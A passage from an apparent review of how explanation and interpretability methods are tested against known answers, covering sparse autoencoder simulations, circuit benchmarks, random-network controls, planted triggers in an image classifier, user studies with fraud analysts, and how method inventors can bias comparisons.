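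Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on activations from a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, with some parts held at or near random values. These are their results for BatchTopK:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions random and fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
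| Encoder random and fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how well the single most relevant latent predicts a concept, such as the topic of a text. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can change the model's answer about one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing its answers about others.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the random versions match fully trained autoencoders. Full training was significantly better in 21 of their 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The version kept near a random start is also less random than it sounds. Its directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting points, so they could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02.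 The version with fixed random directions is a stricter control. It did much worse than full training on reconstruction and editing but came close on probing, so a good probing score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

### Correlation, hierarchy and scale

Real concepts don't occur independently. A text about golden retrievers is always about dogs and seldom about tax law. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built this kind of dependence into a larger simulation with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The program generates each activation vector in four steps:

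1. It draws a random number for each feature, with correlations between features, and activates those whose number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds make some features much more common than others.
2. It switches off any feature whose parent is inactive. The 10,880 features with a place in the hierarchy form 128 family trees. If several children of one parent are active, it keeps one at random.
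3. It draws a strength for each remaining feature and makes children stronger when their parent is strong.
4. It adds up the active directions, about 34 on average, and a constant offset.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with only 4,096 latents because they expect a real network to have more features than any autoencoder has latents. They measured whether the latents pointed in the right directions and whether each one was active at the same times as its best-matching feature.

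Matryoshka autoencoders did best on both measures, although their reconstructions were poor. Matching Pursuit autoencoders had the best reconstructions but did poorly on both measures. A Matching Pursuit autoencoder picks the latent that best fits the activation vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what remains.

To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, since directions overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. For $N$ random directions in $D$ dimensions, a direction's largest overlap with any other is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln N / D}$, or 0.16 in the standard version. (The paper's formula omits the 2 and would give 0.11, but its exact calculation gives 0.15.) As the overlap grew, the other autoencoders explained less of the variance, while Matching Pursuit explained more but got worse at finding the true features.

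Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matching Pursuit exploits superposition noise, the accidental overlap between directions. After the first few subtractions, the remainder consists partly of this overlap, and Matching Pursuit next picks the latent that fits the remainder best, even if that latent's feature is inactive. One usually fits well in 256 dimensions, where there are 16 latents per dimension, compared with fewer than three per dimension in 1,536 dimensions.

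No autoencoder recovered the features perfectly, although the data exactly fitted the method's assumptions. The best autoencoder F1 score for detecting active features was about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for simple classifiers trained on the correct labels. This comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned a separate threshold for each classifier but counted an autoencoder latent as active whenever it was above zero.

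The ranking of designs may also depend on how researchers train them. When Korznikov and colleagues tested their four designs on the same benchmark, TopK ranked first and Matryoshka last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not tested TopK, and they had changed how they trained Matryoshka autoencoders so that fewer latents stopped working.

### Testing the benchmarks

Researchers usually use SAEBench, a suite of proxy metrics, to compare autoencoders for language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used the SynthSAEBench simulation to check whether better autoencoders score better on those metrics. Chanin scored 35 trained autoencoders, three deliberately damaged ones, and a perfect one built from the true features.

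Besides probing, Chanin tested two metrics based on removing latents. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents most relevant to one concept, such as a profession, and checks whether this reduces the accuracy of predictions of that concept more than of related ones. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

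These are the rank correlations between each metric and how closely the autoencoders' directions matched the true ones:

| Metric | Using few latents | Using many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Probing (1 or 16 latents) | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (10 or 500) | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal (10 or 500) | 0.65 | −0.64 |

The probing results are for concepts that combine features the autoencoder had room to learn with others it did not.

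Chanin found that targeted probe perturbation gave no information about quality at its standard setting of 10 latents. It tracked quality better, with a correlation of 0.42, on a negative control made up of concepts too rare for the autoencoders to have learned.

Spurious correlation removal ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones, even at its standard setting of removing 10 latents. A likely reason is that a perfect autoencoder represents a concept with one or two latents, so removing 10 also removes useful information, while an autoencoder that spreads the concept over many latents loses less. This would also explain why better autoencoders scored worse when the metric removed 500 latents. When Chanin varied the simulation, such as by making features more common, the correlation at the standard setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, so a single simulated dataset could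 have been misleading.

Probing performed best, but its scores reach their maximum too easily to distinguish well between autoencoders. On single features that the autoencoders had room to learn, probes using 16 latents were more than 99% accurate for almost every trained autoencoder, although the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Probing also uses only the encoder of an autoencoder, as does the score for how well a language model can describe the latents. When Chanin shuffled the decoder of an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, so that every latent had the wrong direction, the probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857 and the description score stayed at 0.790. The score for causal editing, which uses the decoder, fell from 0.697 to 0.290. In the simulation, probing tracked the quality of the directions presumably because a trained autoencoder with a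 good encoder usually has a good decoder too. A careful researcher would therefore combine probing with a test that depends on the directions.

### Why some latents never activate

Simulation can also isolate the cause of a fault that researchers have seen in real networks. With the same settings, a sparse autoencoder may use nearly all its latents on one network and leave most of them permanently inactive, or dead, on another. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) traces many dead latents to activation vectors whose average $\boldsymbol\mu$ is far from zero.

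Before training, a latent with weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ receives the input

$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol\mu + \mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu).$$

The first term is the same for every token. If it is very negative, the second term never raises the total above zero, so the latent is dead, meaning it never activates. Let $\gamma$ be the size of the average relative to the typical variation around it. For 100,000 tokens, Simon and colleagues derive that a share $\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$ of the latents will be dead for this reason, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is about 0.001% at $\gamma = 1$ and 39% at $\gamma = 15$.

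A TopK autoencoder has even more dead latents because a latent must also be among the k largest to be active. With k = 64 and 8,192 latents, a similar formula gives 98% dead latents at $\gamma = 15$. AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, has a $\gamma$ of about 15, and 98% of the latents in its autoencoder were dead at the start of training.

In the simulation, Simon and colleagues set $\gamma$ themselves, and the share of dead latents rose with it, closely following the predicted curve. They then measured $\gamma$ in 454 combinations of real models and layers, where its rank correlations with the two kinds of dead latent were 0.82 and 0.89. Subtracting the average from the activations before training reduced the initial share of dead latents on AlphaFold3 to under 5%.

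### Circuits with known answers

To learn how a network uses the features they find, researchers look for circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to reproduce a particular behaviour. Researchers represent the network as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads (which move information between tokens), and whose edges are the paths between them. To test an edge, they run the network on two prompts that should give different answers and replace the information on that edge in one run with the information from the other. If the output hardly changes, they leave the edge out of the circuit.

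A researcher who starts from a known program can say which edges belong in the circuit. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) describes two tools that make this possible. Tracr is a compiler that turns a program written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, into transformer weights. Suppose the program reports what fraction of the letters so far are x. One step marks each letter as x or not, and another averages the marks. Tracr can implement the marking in a feed-forward block (which processes each token separately) and the averaging in an attention head. The correct circuit then consists of those two components and the paths that carry their information.

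Compiled weights look quite different from those produced by ordinary training, so a method could do well on them just because they are tidy. InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, therefore uses the compiled network as a template for training a new one. During training, a component's activations are swapped between two inputs, and the weights are adjusted until the output changes as it would in the original algorithm. The new network keeps the known circuit, but its weights are more like those of an ordinarily trained network.

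Tan and colleagues needed more examples to train a graph neural network, which learns from nodes and their connections, to recognise circuits in networks it had not seen. They applied InterpBench's training procedure to 30 more programs, but only eight of the resulting networks reproduced their program well enough to keep. The benchmark may therefore favour programs that are easy for networks to learn.

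Tan and colleagues tested their method on 16 held-out cases, using the area under the ROC curve to measure how well it separated circuit edges from the rest. The median was 0.946, and it fell to 0.926 when they removed the connections that let the graph network combine information from neighbouring edges. This gap is small compared with the variation between cases, as the middle half of the scores ran from 0.841 to 0.980. Another method, which fits a separate explainer to each network, had a median of 0.950. Tan and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and limit their conclusions to networks of this kind. Their method in particular calls for caution because it learned from circuits made by the same procedure as the test cases and may have picked up patterns specific to that procedure.

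### Explanations of random networks

Networks with random weights offer another check because they have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. It tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

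The paper cites similar results for heatmaps, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery, all of which can produce plausible explanations of random networks. It also demonstrates the same problem with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A probe can predict whether a film review is positive with better-than-chance accuracy even when the language model's weights are random.

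Correcting for multiple tests would not remove this result, because a random network still turns "terrible" and "wonderful" into different vectors, and the probe can learn to tell them apart. This doesn't show that the network has learned about sentiment. Similarly, a plausible explanation of a random network isn't necessarily false, since a circuit found in the network may correctly describe what it computes.

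The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with many random ones instead of with guessing. If $B$ random networks go through the same analysis, the p-value is

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

With 100 random networks, the lowest possible value is about 0.01.

The researchers applied this test to BERT, an older language model. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than on random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers passed. The layers that failed may still contain the information, but the probe results didn't establish that training had added any.

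In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. Probes on the word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while passing them through the trained layers increased it slightly. By the final layer, probes did clearly better on the trained model than on the random versions. Training therefore improved the predictions, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

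A more basic problem, the paper argues, is that several explanations may fit equally well. Suppose two components $A$ and $B$ both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either is 1. If a researcher disables $B$, the output is still correct, so $A$ alone looks like the circuit. The same test supports $B$ alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable.

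Further interventions can separate the candidates in this case. If the researcher sets the input to 0 and forces $A$ to 1, the real network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only $B$ predicts 0. Forcing $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit containing only $A$ in the same way, so only the circuit with both components remains. In a large network, researchers may not know which interventions would separate the candidates. The paper recommends that they report all the explanations that fit equally well, rather than just the one their method returned.

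It also asks them to specify the behaviour and inputs they want to explain, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. They should report how much error remains in the best explanation and how much the explanation changes with new data, random seeds or analysis settings.

The choice of control depends on the claim. Randomising every weight tests whether training mattered at all, while randomising everything except the word embeddings tests whether the later layers add anything. Randomising one block tests whether the result depends on that block. These controls need not take much compute, even for large models. Several need at most one extra run of the network, and 20 random versions are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05.

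## Whether the findings hold for real data, real models and real users

The main objection to simulation studies is that an explanation method could pass every simulated test and still fail in use. Simulated cases tend to be simpler than real ones, and researchers choose the scenarios, sometimes without noticing that their choices favor one method.

Findings from simulation studies may not hold in practice for three reasons. Real data contain skewed distributions, odd values and complex correlations that simulated data often lack. A model trained on real data may work in ways that no simulated or hand-built model does. People may also fail to make use of an explanation even when it is correct.

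### Building real data into the simulation

Sauer, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data*, call a simulated process realistic if it reflects some real one. They call a set of processes practically relevant if its settings occur as often as they do in the applications the study is meant to inform. A correlation of 0.99 between two features is realistic, because some real datasets contain one, but a study that used it in half its scenarios would be a poor guide to typical hospital records. Reviewers found that simulated meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, often included more studies than real ones do.

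One remedy is to take the simulation's settings from real data. In a parametric simulation, the researcher writes down a model of the data and estimates its parameters from a real dataset. Liu and colleagues made their artificial wine data this way, which kept the covariances of the real measurements but lost any skew or curved relationships. The researcher knows every part of a parametric simulation and can publish it even when the original data are private.

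Using estimates as the true values in a simulation can cause problems, though. Sauer and colleagues point out that an estimated difference between two treatments is almost never exactly zero, even if the true difference is. Similarly, a simulation that used fitted coefficients for every feature would contain no irrelevant features, so it couldn't measure false positives unless the researcher set some coefficients to zero. It would also be circular to take the "true" importance scores from one of the methods under test, because that method would have an unfair advantage. Sauer and colleagues suggest combining the estimates of all the competing methods instead.

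Semi-synthetic data combine real inputs with a simulated target or a planted signal. The earlier leukaemia experiment, for example, used real gene activity and an invented drug response. This design keeps correlations that are too complex to specify by hand, and the researcher still knows which features produced the target. But the rule that produces the target is invented and may be unrealistic. The leukaemia experiment used 40 genes picked at random, which is unlike how most diseases work. The researcher also doesn't know the distribution of the features, so they can't calculate exact observational Shapley values. Sauer and colleagues add that accidental correlations in the real dataset can enter the simulation unnoticed, and that nobody can reproduce the study without the full dataset.

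A synthetic copy imitates the whole dataset, including how the features relate to the target. In *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, Islam, Weber and colleagues made one from private data on flight delays and trained a new model on it. The copy protects the original records and is meant to preserve each feature's behaviour. However, nobody knows the rule behind the real delays, so copying the data doesn't reveal the correct attributions.

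Islam and colleagues therefore use another explanation method, AddCBR, as the reference. It multiplies each feature's value by a weight that is the same for every flight, then rescales the products to add up to the prediction. If rain caused long delays only at busy airports, a single weight for rain could not represent this, and a method that described it correctly would get a lower score. A high score shows agreement with AddCBR, which is weaker evidence than agreement with a known answer.

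All three designs depend on which datasets the researcher starts from. Sauer and colleagues say that parametric simulations based on real data almost always use only one or two datasets, and that researchers rarely justify the choice. They recommend naming a database and the inclusion criteria in advance, then deriving one scenario from each dataset. The scenarios then have combinations of sample size, correlations and noise level that occur in real data, whereas a full factorial design also includes combinations that may not.

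### Agreement with language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared their results for sparse autoencoders on simulated activation vectors with earlier findings from real language models. Three of the results described earlier match those findings: Matryoshka autoencoders have good latents but reconstruct poorly, Matching Pursuit autoencoders reconstruct well but have poor latents, and classifiers trained on labelled examples detect concepts better than autoencoders do. The simulation also reproduced two other findings. Having more active latents detects more of the true activations but produces more false positives, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders perform almost equally well.

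The pattern for Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit autoencoders largely held when the researchers varied the correlations, the hierarchy and how often features were active. This agreement makes it less likely that the simulation leaves out whatever produces these five results in language models.

But it is weaker evidence than it may seem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso knew the findings in advance, and they adjusted the training of the JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders to suit the simulated data. The trade-off between catching activations and raising false alarms would probably appear in almost any simulation. The results for language models come partly from SAEBench, and Chanin later found some of its metrics unreliable. When Korznikov and colleagues trained their own autoencoders on the same simulated data, Matryoshka came last.

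Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to guess how many features to simulate and how strongly to correlate them, because nobody knows these values for real models. They also assume that every concept is a single direction, and they warn of "unknown unknowns" that nobody has thought to simulate.

A prediction that researchers later confirm is more convincing than a match with known results. For example, Simon and colleagues' prediction about dead latents largely held across hundreds of combinations of real models and layers. Researchers could test the explanation for Matching Pursuit's failure in a similar way. If Matching Pursuit exploits accidental overlap between directions, its advantage in reconstruction should shrink in wider language models, where directions overlap less.

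### Flaws planted in a real classifier

Researchers can also plant a known flaw in a real network. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) further trained a network that classified ImageNet photographs, using data with some altered labels, so that each of 12 triggers could make it give a particular wrong answer. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into the photograph, four were style changes across the whole image, such as an elephant-skin texture, and four were ordinary objects. For example, a fork could make the network classify a photograph as a cicada.

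Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on photographs that contained a pasted trigger. Most located the trigger little or no better than an edge detector did, even though the researchers had blurred its edges. Clark and colleagues got a similar result with Tetris shapes on noise, so the finding seems to hold for photographs and a large network too.

The main test used methods that need no examples of the trigger. These methods generate images that push the network towards the wrong answer, in the hope that a person will recognise the trigger in them. A thousand people took part, 100 for each of nine methods and 100 who saw the output of all nine. For each flaw, they picked the trigger from eight options, so random guesses would be right 12.5% of the time. People using the best single method chose correctly 49% of the time, and no method succeeded when the trigger was a change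 of style.

A follow-up, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), reports that one entry beat the 49% record. That entry and one other also identified all four triggers that the organisers had kept secret: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Changes of style remained unsolved.

Both entries that found every secret trigger compared the flawed network with a clean one. A developer looking for an unknown flaw usually has no clean copy, so these methods might do worse in practice. The planted flaws may also be unusually easy to find, because planting a flaw through training tends to create a strong link between the trigger and the wrong answer.

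### Algorithms that stand in for people

Studies with people are slow and expensive. Casper and colleagues tried to replace their participants with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but people did better and were more consistent. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes training a stand-in for participants on each task, called a SimEval. A SimEval would come just before user studies in Sankaran's ordering of tests.

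The researcher first chooses a question that a user might ask, such as whether raising one feature would raise the model's output, and generates many cases with known answers. They then train a second model, the agent, on exactly what a person would see, which may include the input, the prediction and the explanation. The agent's accuracy on new cases shows how much useful information the explanation contains for that question.

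Chen and colleagues compared agents with online workers, 20 for each type of explanation. One task asked about raising a feature. The other asked whether someone had filled in missing ages with the average age in the training data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Explanation | Raising a feature: agent | Raising a feature: people | Missing ages: agent | Missing ages: people |
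|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 | 100 | 67.4 |
| Additive model | 63.5 | 45.7 | 100 | 64.4 |
| No explanation | 60.3 | 48.6 | 67.3 | 40.7 |

LIME was the best explanation for one task and the worst for the other, for both agents and people. Its success on the first task makes sense because its coefficients estimate how the output changes as a feature changes. SHAP scores, by contrast, are relative to the average, so in a linear model a feature with weight 2, value 1 and average 3 gets a score of −4, even though raising the feature's value would raise the output.

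The agents were far more accurate than the people, so their scores don't predict how well people will do. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to rely only on large differences between agents and to use those differences to choose which explanations to test on people.

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) gave its simulated users human limits. Each was a decision tree at most two levels deep that received rounded numbers. In one version, it could add up only the two largest attributions, as a person in a hurry might. The researchers then tested the simulation's predictions on 156 people, using invented problems about the health of aliens so that prior knowledge couldn't help.

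The simulation had predicted 17 differences between types of explanation. Seven were statistically significant among all participants and 13 among the better-scoring half of each group, and none was significant in the opposite direction. The figure of 13 probably overstates how well the simulation predicted real users' results, because Nofshin and colleagues selected the better half by the same score they were comparing, which reduces the spread and makes differences look more certain. They had also favoured test questions on which the simulated users showed the predicted effect.

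### Fraud analysts

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) studied three professional fraud analysts doing their normal work. The analysts reviewed real online purchases that a random forest had rated as neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. They could approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. Besides the purchase details, they saw the forest's risk score, either alone or with an explanation listing six features. Some of the explanations were fakes that listed random or irrelevant features. The main measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions.

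In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) later ran SimEvals on the same task. They trained each agent on 1,000 purchases and tested it on 500.

| Shown with the purchase | Revenue lost by analysts | Analysts' seconds per decision | Revenue lost by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score only | 8.9% | 51 | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 8.1% |
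| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 7.1% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 10.3% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 | not tested |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | not tested |

None of the explanations significantly reduced the analysts' losses, and overall they slowed the analysts down. Fake explanations did about as well as real ones, but the analysts reported more confidence in their decisions when they had real explanations.

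An earlier study with the same analysts had concluded that explanations made them more accurate. In that study, half of the purchases were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the company's real review queue, and the researchers counted every error equally regardless of its cost. Amarasinghe and colleagues think these differences help explain the reversal. If so, unrealistic data can lead to the wrong conclusion even when the users are real. But they tested only three analysts themselves and presented the conditions in a fixed order. Among the explanations, TreeSHAP came first and the fakes came last, and by then the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations.

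The agents showed no significant benefit from explanations either, and Martin and colleagues take this match as initial evidence in favour of SimEvals. The evidence is weak, because two studies too small to detect a difference will usually both fail to find one. The 90% interval for the agent's loss with the score alone ran from 4.7% to 12.7%, so the simulation could have missed even a large benefit.

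The agents' results match the analysts' less closely in the details. The agents lost least with TreeInterpreter, while the analysts lost least with the score alone. The agents also predicted the analysts' individual decisions no better than the original risk score did. Martin and colleagues suggest that analysts may use outside knowledge and may not have time to examine everything they are shown.

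### When a failure in simulation counts

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their simulation a "lower-bound test". Sparse autoencoders are based on the assumption that concepts are directions that add up, and the simulated data satisfy this assumption exactly. They argue that a design that fails on these data is unlikely to work on a language model, for which the assumption may be only partly true. Success on the simulated data is weaker evidence about how a design will perform on a language model, because the design might still depend on the assumption.

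Failing an easy simulation is stronger evidence about a method than passing one. In an invented example, suppose half of all methods work in practice, and 95% of those pass the simulation, as do 60% of the methods that don't work. A method that passes then has a 61% chance of working in practice, only slightly above the initial 50%, while a method that fails has an 11% chance.

This reasoning holds only if the simulation is easier than reality in every respect that affects the method, and the autoencoder simulation may not be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose its overlap between directions, about 0.15, to resemble a small language model with a billion features. They calculate that in a model with 6,000 dimensions, the overlap would be below 0.1 even with ten trillion features. Since Matching Pursuit does worse as the overlap grows, its failure may be milder in a large model.

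Some failures occur only in scenarios that would never arise in practice. Gradient × input, for example, did badly on Lee and colleagues' hand-built logical OR network but well on networks trained to do the same task. If training never produces a network like the hand-built one, the first result is a poor reason to reject the method. A failure is also uninformative if the test scored the method against the wrong target quantity or gave it too few samples. Casper and colleagues are unsure how much a failure on their planted flaws should count against a method. Nobody found the changes of style, but those triggers may have been too hard for people to recognise.

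By contrast, when a scenario is harsher than any real case, a method's success is strong evidence and its failure means little. To find out how a scenario compares with real cases, researchers have to measure the relevant property in those cases. For example, if a method fails when two features have a correlation above 0.95, they can count how many datasets in a public collection contain such a pair. If a third of them do, the failure is a good reason to avoid the method on data of that kind.

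## Why comparisons of the same methods disagree

Published studies disagree about which explanation method is best. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) used 20 metrics to compare 17 methods for images and 3D data. It also put 18 earlier evaluations into one table, with a row for each study and a column for each method. Most of the cells are empty because each earlier study compared only 2 to 11 methods. Where the studies overlap, they sometimes contradict each other. For example, Grad-CAM did well in some and badly in others. Expected Gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, was consistently among the best in the new comparison, but none of the earlier studies had tested it.

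Arras and colleagues found that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) was the best method on their computer-rendered scenes. But when Klein and colleagues later tested LRP, also on images, its average rank for faithfulness to the model was 12.5 out of 17.

### Where the differences come from

The two studies of LRP measured different things. Arras and colleagues checked whether LRP assigned importance to the object the question was about. Klein and colleagues had no known right answer, so they used proxy metrics. Even studies with a known right answer can differ in what they count as right, as the conflicting results for SHAP and SHAPR suggest.

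Comparisons can also disagree because they use different scores. LRP tends to assign importance to very few pixels, and Klein and colleagues attribute its low rank to this, because the heatmap leaves out other pixels that the network needs. But if those few pixels all lie on the right object, LRP gets the highest possible score when the measure is the share of importance inside the mask.

Metrics that are supposed to measure the same property can also disagree. Occlusion, which covers patches of an image and records the change in output, ranked 3rd on one faithfulness metric and 16th on another. The first metric, Region Perturbation, also covers patches, so it almost repeats occlusion's calculation. The second, Pixel Flipping, changes individual pixels, but occlusion doesn't distinguish between pixels within a patch. Klein and colleagues tested whether the ranks from their 11 faithfulness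 metrics agreed better than random ranks would. On images, the ranks agreed better than random in every case for Expected Gradients, in no case for occlusion, and in 44% of cases on average.

Klein and colleagues therefore average the ranks over many metrics. The average depends less on any one metric, but it isn't necessarily closer to the truth. Several of the metrics work in similar ways, so the average counts much the same evidence more than once.

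A method's rank can also depend on the type of data. LIME's average faithfulness rank was 14.7 out of 17 on images but 5.2 out of 14 on point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. Within one type of data, most rankings were similar across datasets and networks. LRP was an exception, partly because it needs different rules for transformers.

Researchers also tune the methods differently. Arras and colleagues chose settings using the known masks, while Klein and colleagues chose them by looking at the heatmaps. The top five methods in the newer study held up under other reasonable settings, but *Feature salience* cites earlier work in which attributions changed with the settings. Software packages can also give different results for a method of the same name. Burk and colleagues ran several importance methods in more than one package. Permutation importance scores were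 almost the same in every package, apart from their scale, but one package's marginal SAGE scores had a different pattern from the others.

Finally, some disagreements are due to chance. Klein and colleagues scored 50 inputs for each combination of data, network, method and metric, and did not retrain their networks with other random seeds. A new training run might have changed the ranking of methods with similar scores.

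### When inventors design the test

If researchers chose their designs without regard to the result, many of these differences would average out over a large number of studies. But many evaluations appear in papers that introduce a new method, whose inventors also choose the test.

Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, took two pairs of methods for analysing genetic and other molecular data and tested each method on the study design from the other method's paper. Three of the four did worse than in their own papers, mainly because the data were different. One of these, SFMEB, had ranked first in 13 of 15 settings in its own paper but ranked last in 17 of 24 settings in the other design. NEMO, the method that did not do worse, was the only one whose developers had reused the design of an earlier comparison study.

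Four methods are too few to show how common this is. Bias is one possible cause. Another is that inventors know best how to run their own method and often develop it for the kind of data used in their field.

### AINET, a method with no expected advantage

In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2023) invented a prediction method that they expected to be no better than existing ones. They confirmed this in a simulation, then deliberately made the method look superior.

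They called it the adaptive importance elastic net, or AINET. An ordinary elastic net is a regression that penalises large coefficients. AINET first trains a random forest and uses its importance scores to penalise important features less. The penalty on feature $j$ is multiplied by

$$w_j = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{IMP}_j}{\sum_k \mathrm{IMP}_k},$$

where $\mathrm{IMP}_j$ is the feature's importance. This sounds sensible, but it changes little when there are many features. With 50 features, the average weight is 0.98, and a feature with three times the average importance still gets 0.94.

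Before the main study, Pawel and colleagues preregistered their protocol by publishing a time-stamped plan. They would simulate patients who either had or didn't have a medical event, and predict each patient's risk. The 128 planned scenarios differed in sample size, correlations, event rate and number of events per feature. They would compare AINET with logistic regression, the elastic net, the adaptive elastic net (another weighted version) and a random forest. The main score was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0). Based on a pilot, they chose 2,000 repetitions per scenario to keep the Monte Carlo error below 0.0001.

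AINET performed almost exactly like the elastic net and did not improve on logistic regression. It did beat the adaptive elastic net in the scenarios that the paper uses as its illustration. Pawel and colleagues then took three steps:

1. **They changed the data-generating process.** They made most features irrelevant and added a nonlinear effect. AINET now beat logistic regression when there were few events per feature.
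2. **They dropped a competitor.** AINET was still hardly better than the elastic net, so they removed the elastic net. As an excuse, they suggest that the comparison still included a less flexible method, a more flexible one and a similarly flexible one.
3. **They reported selectively.** They showed only scenarios with few events per feature. A researcher could justify this by the journal's word limit, or by presenting AINET as a method for data with many features.

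The final figure makes AINET look better than three established methods. AINET's lead in the chosen scenarios was not due to chance, so more repetitions would not have removed it. The elastic net did about as well as AINET in the altered scenarios, so the lead presumably came from the ordinary penalty rather than from AINET's new weights. Readers can't see this because the figure leaves out the elastic net.

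### What a reader could detect

A reader of the published paper would have a fair chance of catching only the second step.

| Step | What a reader could notice | A similar step for an explanation method |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the data | Very little, because the new scenarios look reasonable | Raising the correlation between features until the new method leads |
| Dropping a competitor | The missing elastic net, since AINET is a version of it | Leaving the edge detector out of a test on images |
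| Reporting selectively | The narrow range of scenarios, but not the unfavourable results | Showing only the type of background or network that suits the method |

Pawel and colleagues list other practices that a reviewer can't see without a protocol, such as switching to a different score or stopping the simulation when the favoured method is ahead. Researchers can also try several random seeds and report one that favours their method. If two methods are equally good, the new one has about an even chance of coming out ahead in each short run, so it has a 97% chance of leading at least once in five seeds.

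In a study of explanations, a researcher can also change which answer counts as right. Someone whose method did badly against interventional Shapley values could switch to observational ones and give a respectable reason. Researchers can also fit the method to the score. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does this openly by optimising the area under insertion and deletion curves, which record how the output changes as pixels are added or removed in order of importance. A high score on those curves is then weak evidence that the method is good in other respects.

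A benchmark design that suits a new method is not proof of misconduct. Katakam's benchmark suited AGOP-IxG, which suppresses irrelevant features, but Katakam also reported a test in which AGOP-IxG came last, and concluded that no method was best in every case.

### Neutral comparisons

One remedy is for other people to do the comparing. Anne-Laure Boulesteix and colleagues argued for neutral comparison studies in 2013. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) describes such studies as focused on the comparison itself and ideally run by people who know all the methods equally well and make design choices on rational grounds. But few people know a dozen methods equally well, and outsiders can check neutrality only roughly, for instance by looking at the researchers' earlier publications. Journals also tend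 to prefer new methods to comparisons of old ones.

Neutral researchers still have to make choices that affect the result. Nießl and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting patients' survival. They varied which datasets they included, how they scored the methods, how they handled failed runs and how they combined the results, which gave 288 combinations. Twelve of the 13 methods came first or second in at least one combination. Even a method that ignores all information about the individual patient could come third. The choice of score and datasets made the most difference.

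Even so, a model using only clinical information ranked first or second in about half of the combinations. A neutral study can report this kind of stability in addition to a single ranking.

### Protocols and shared code

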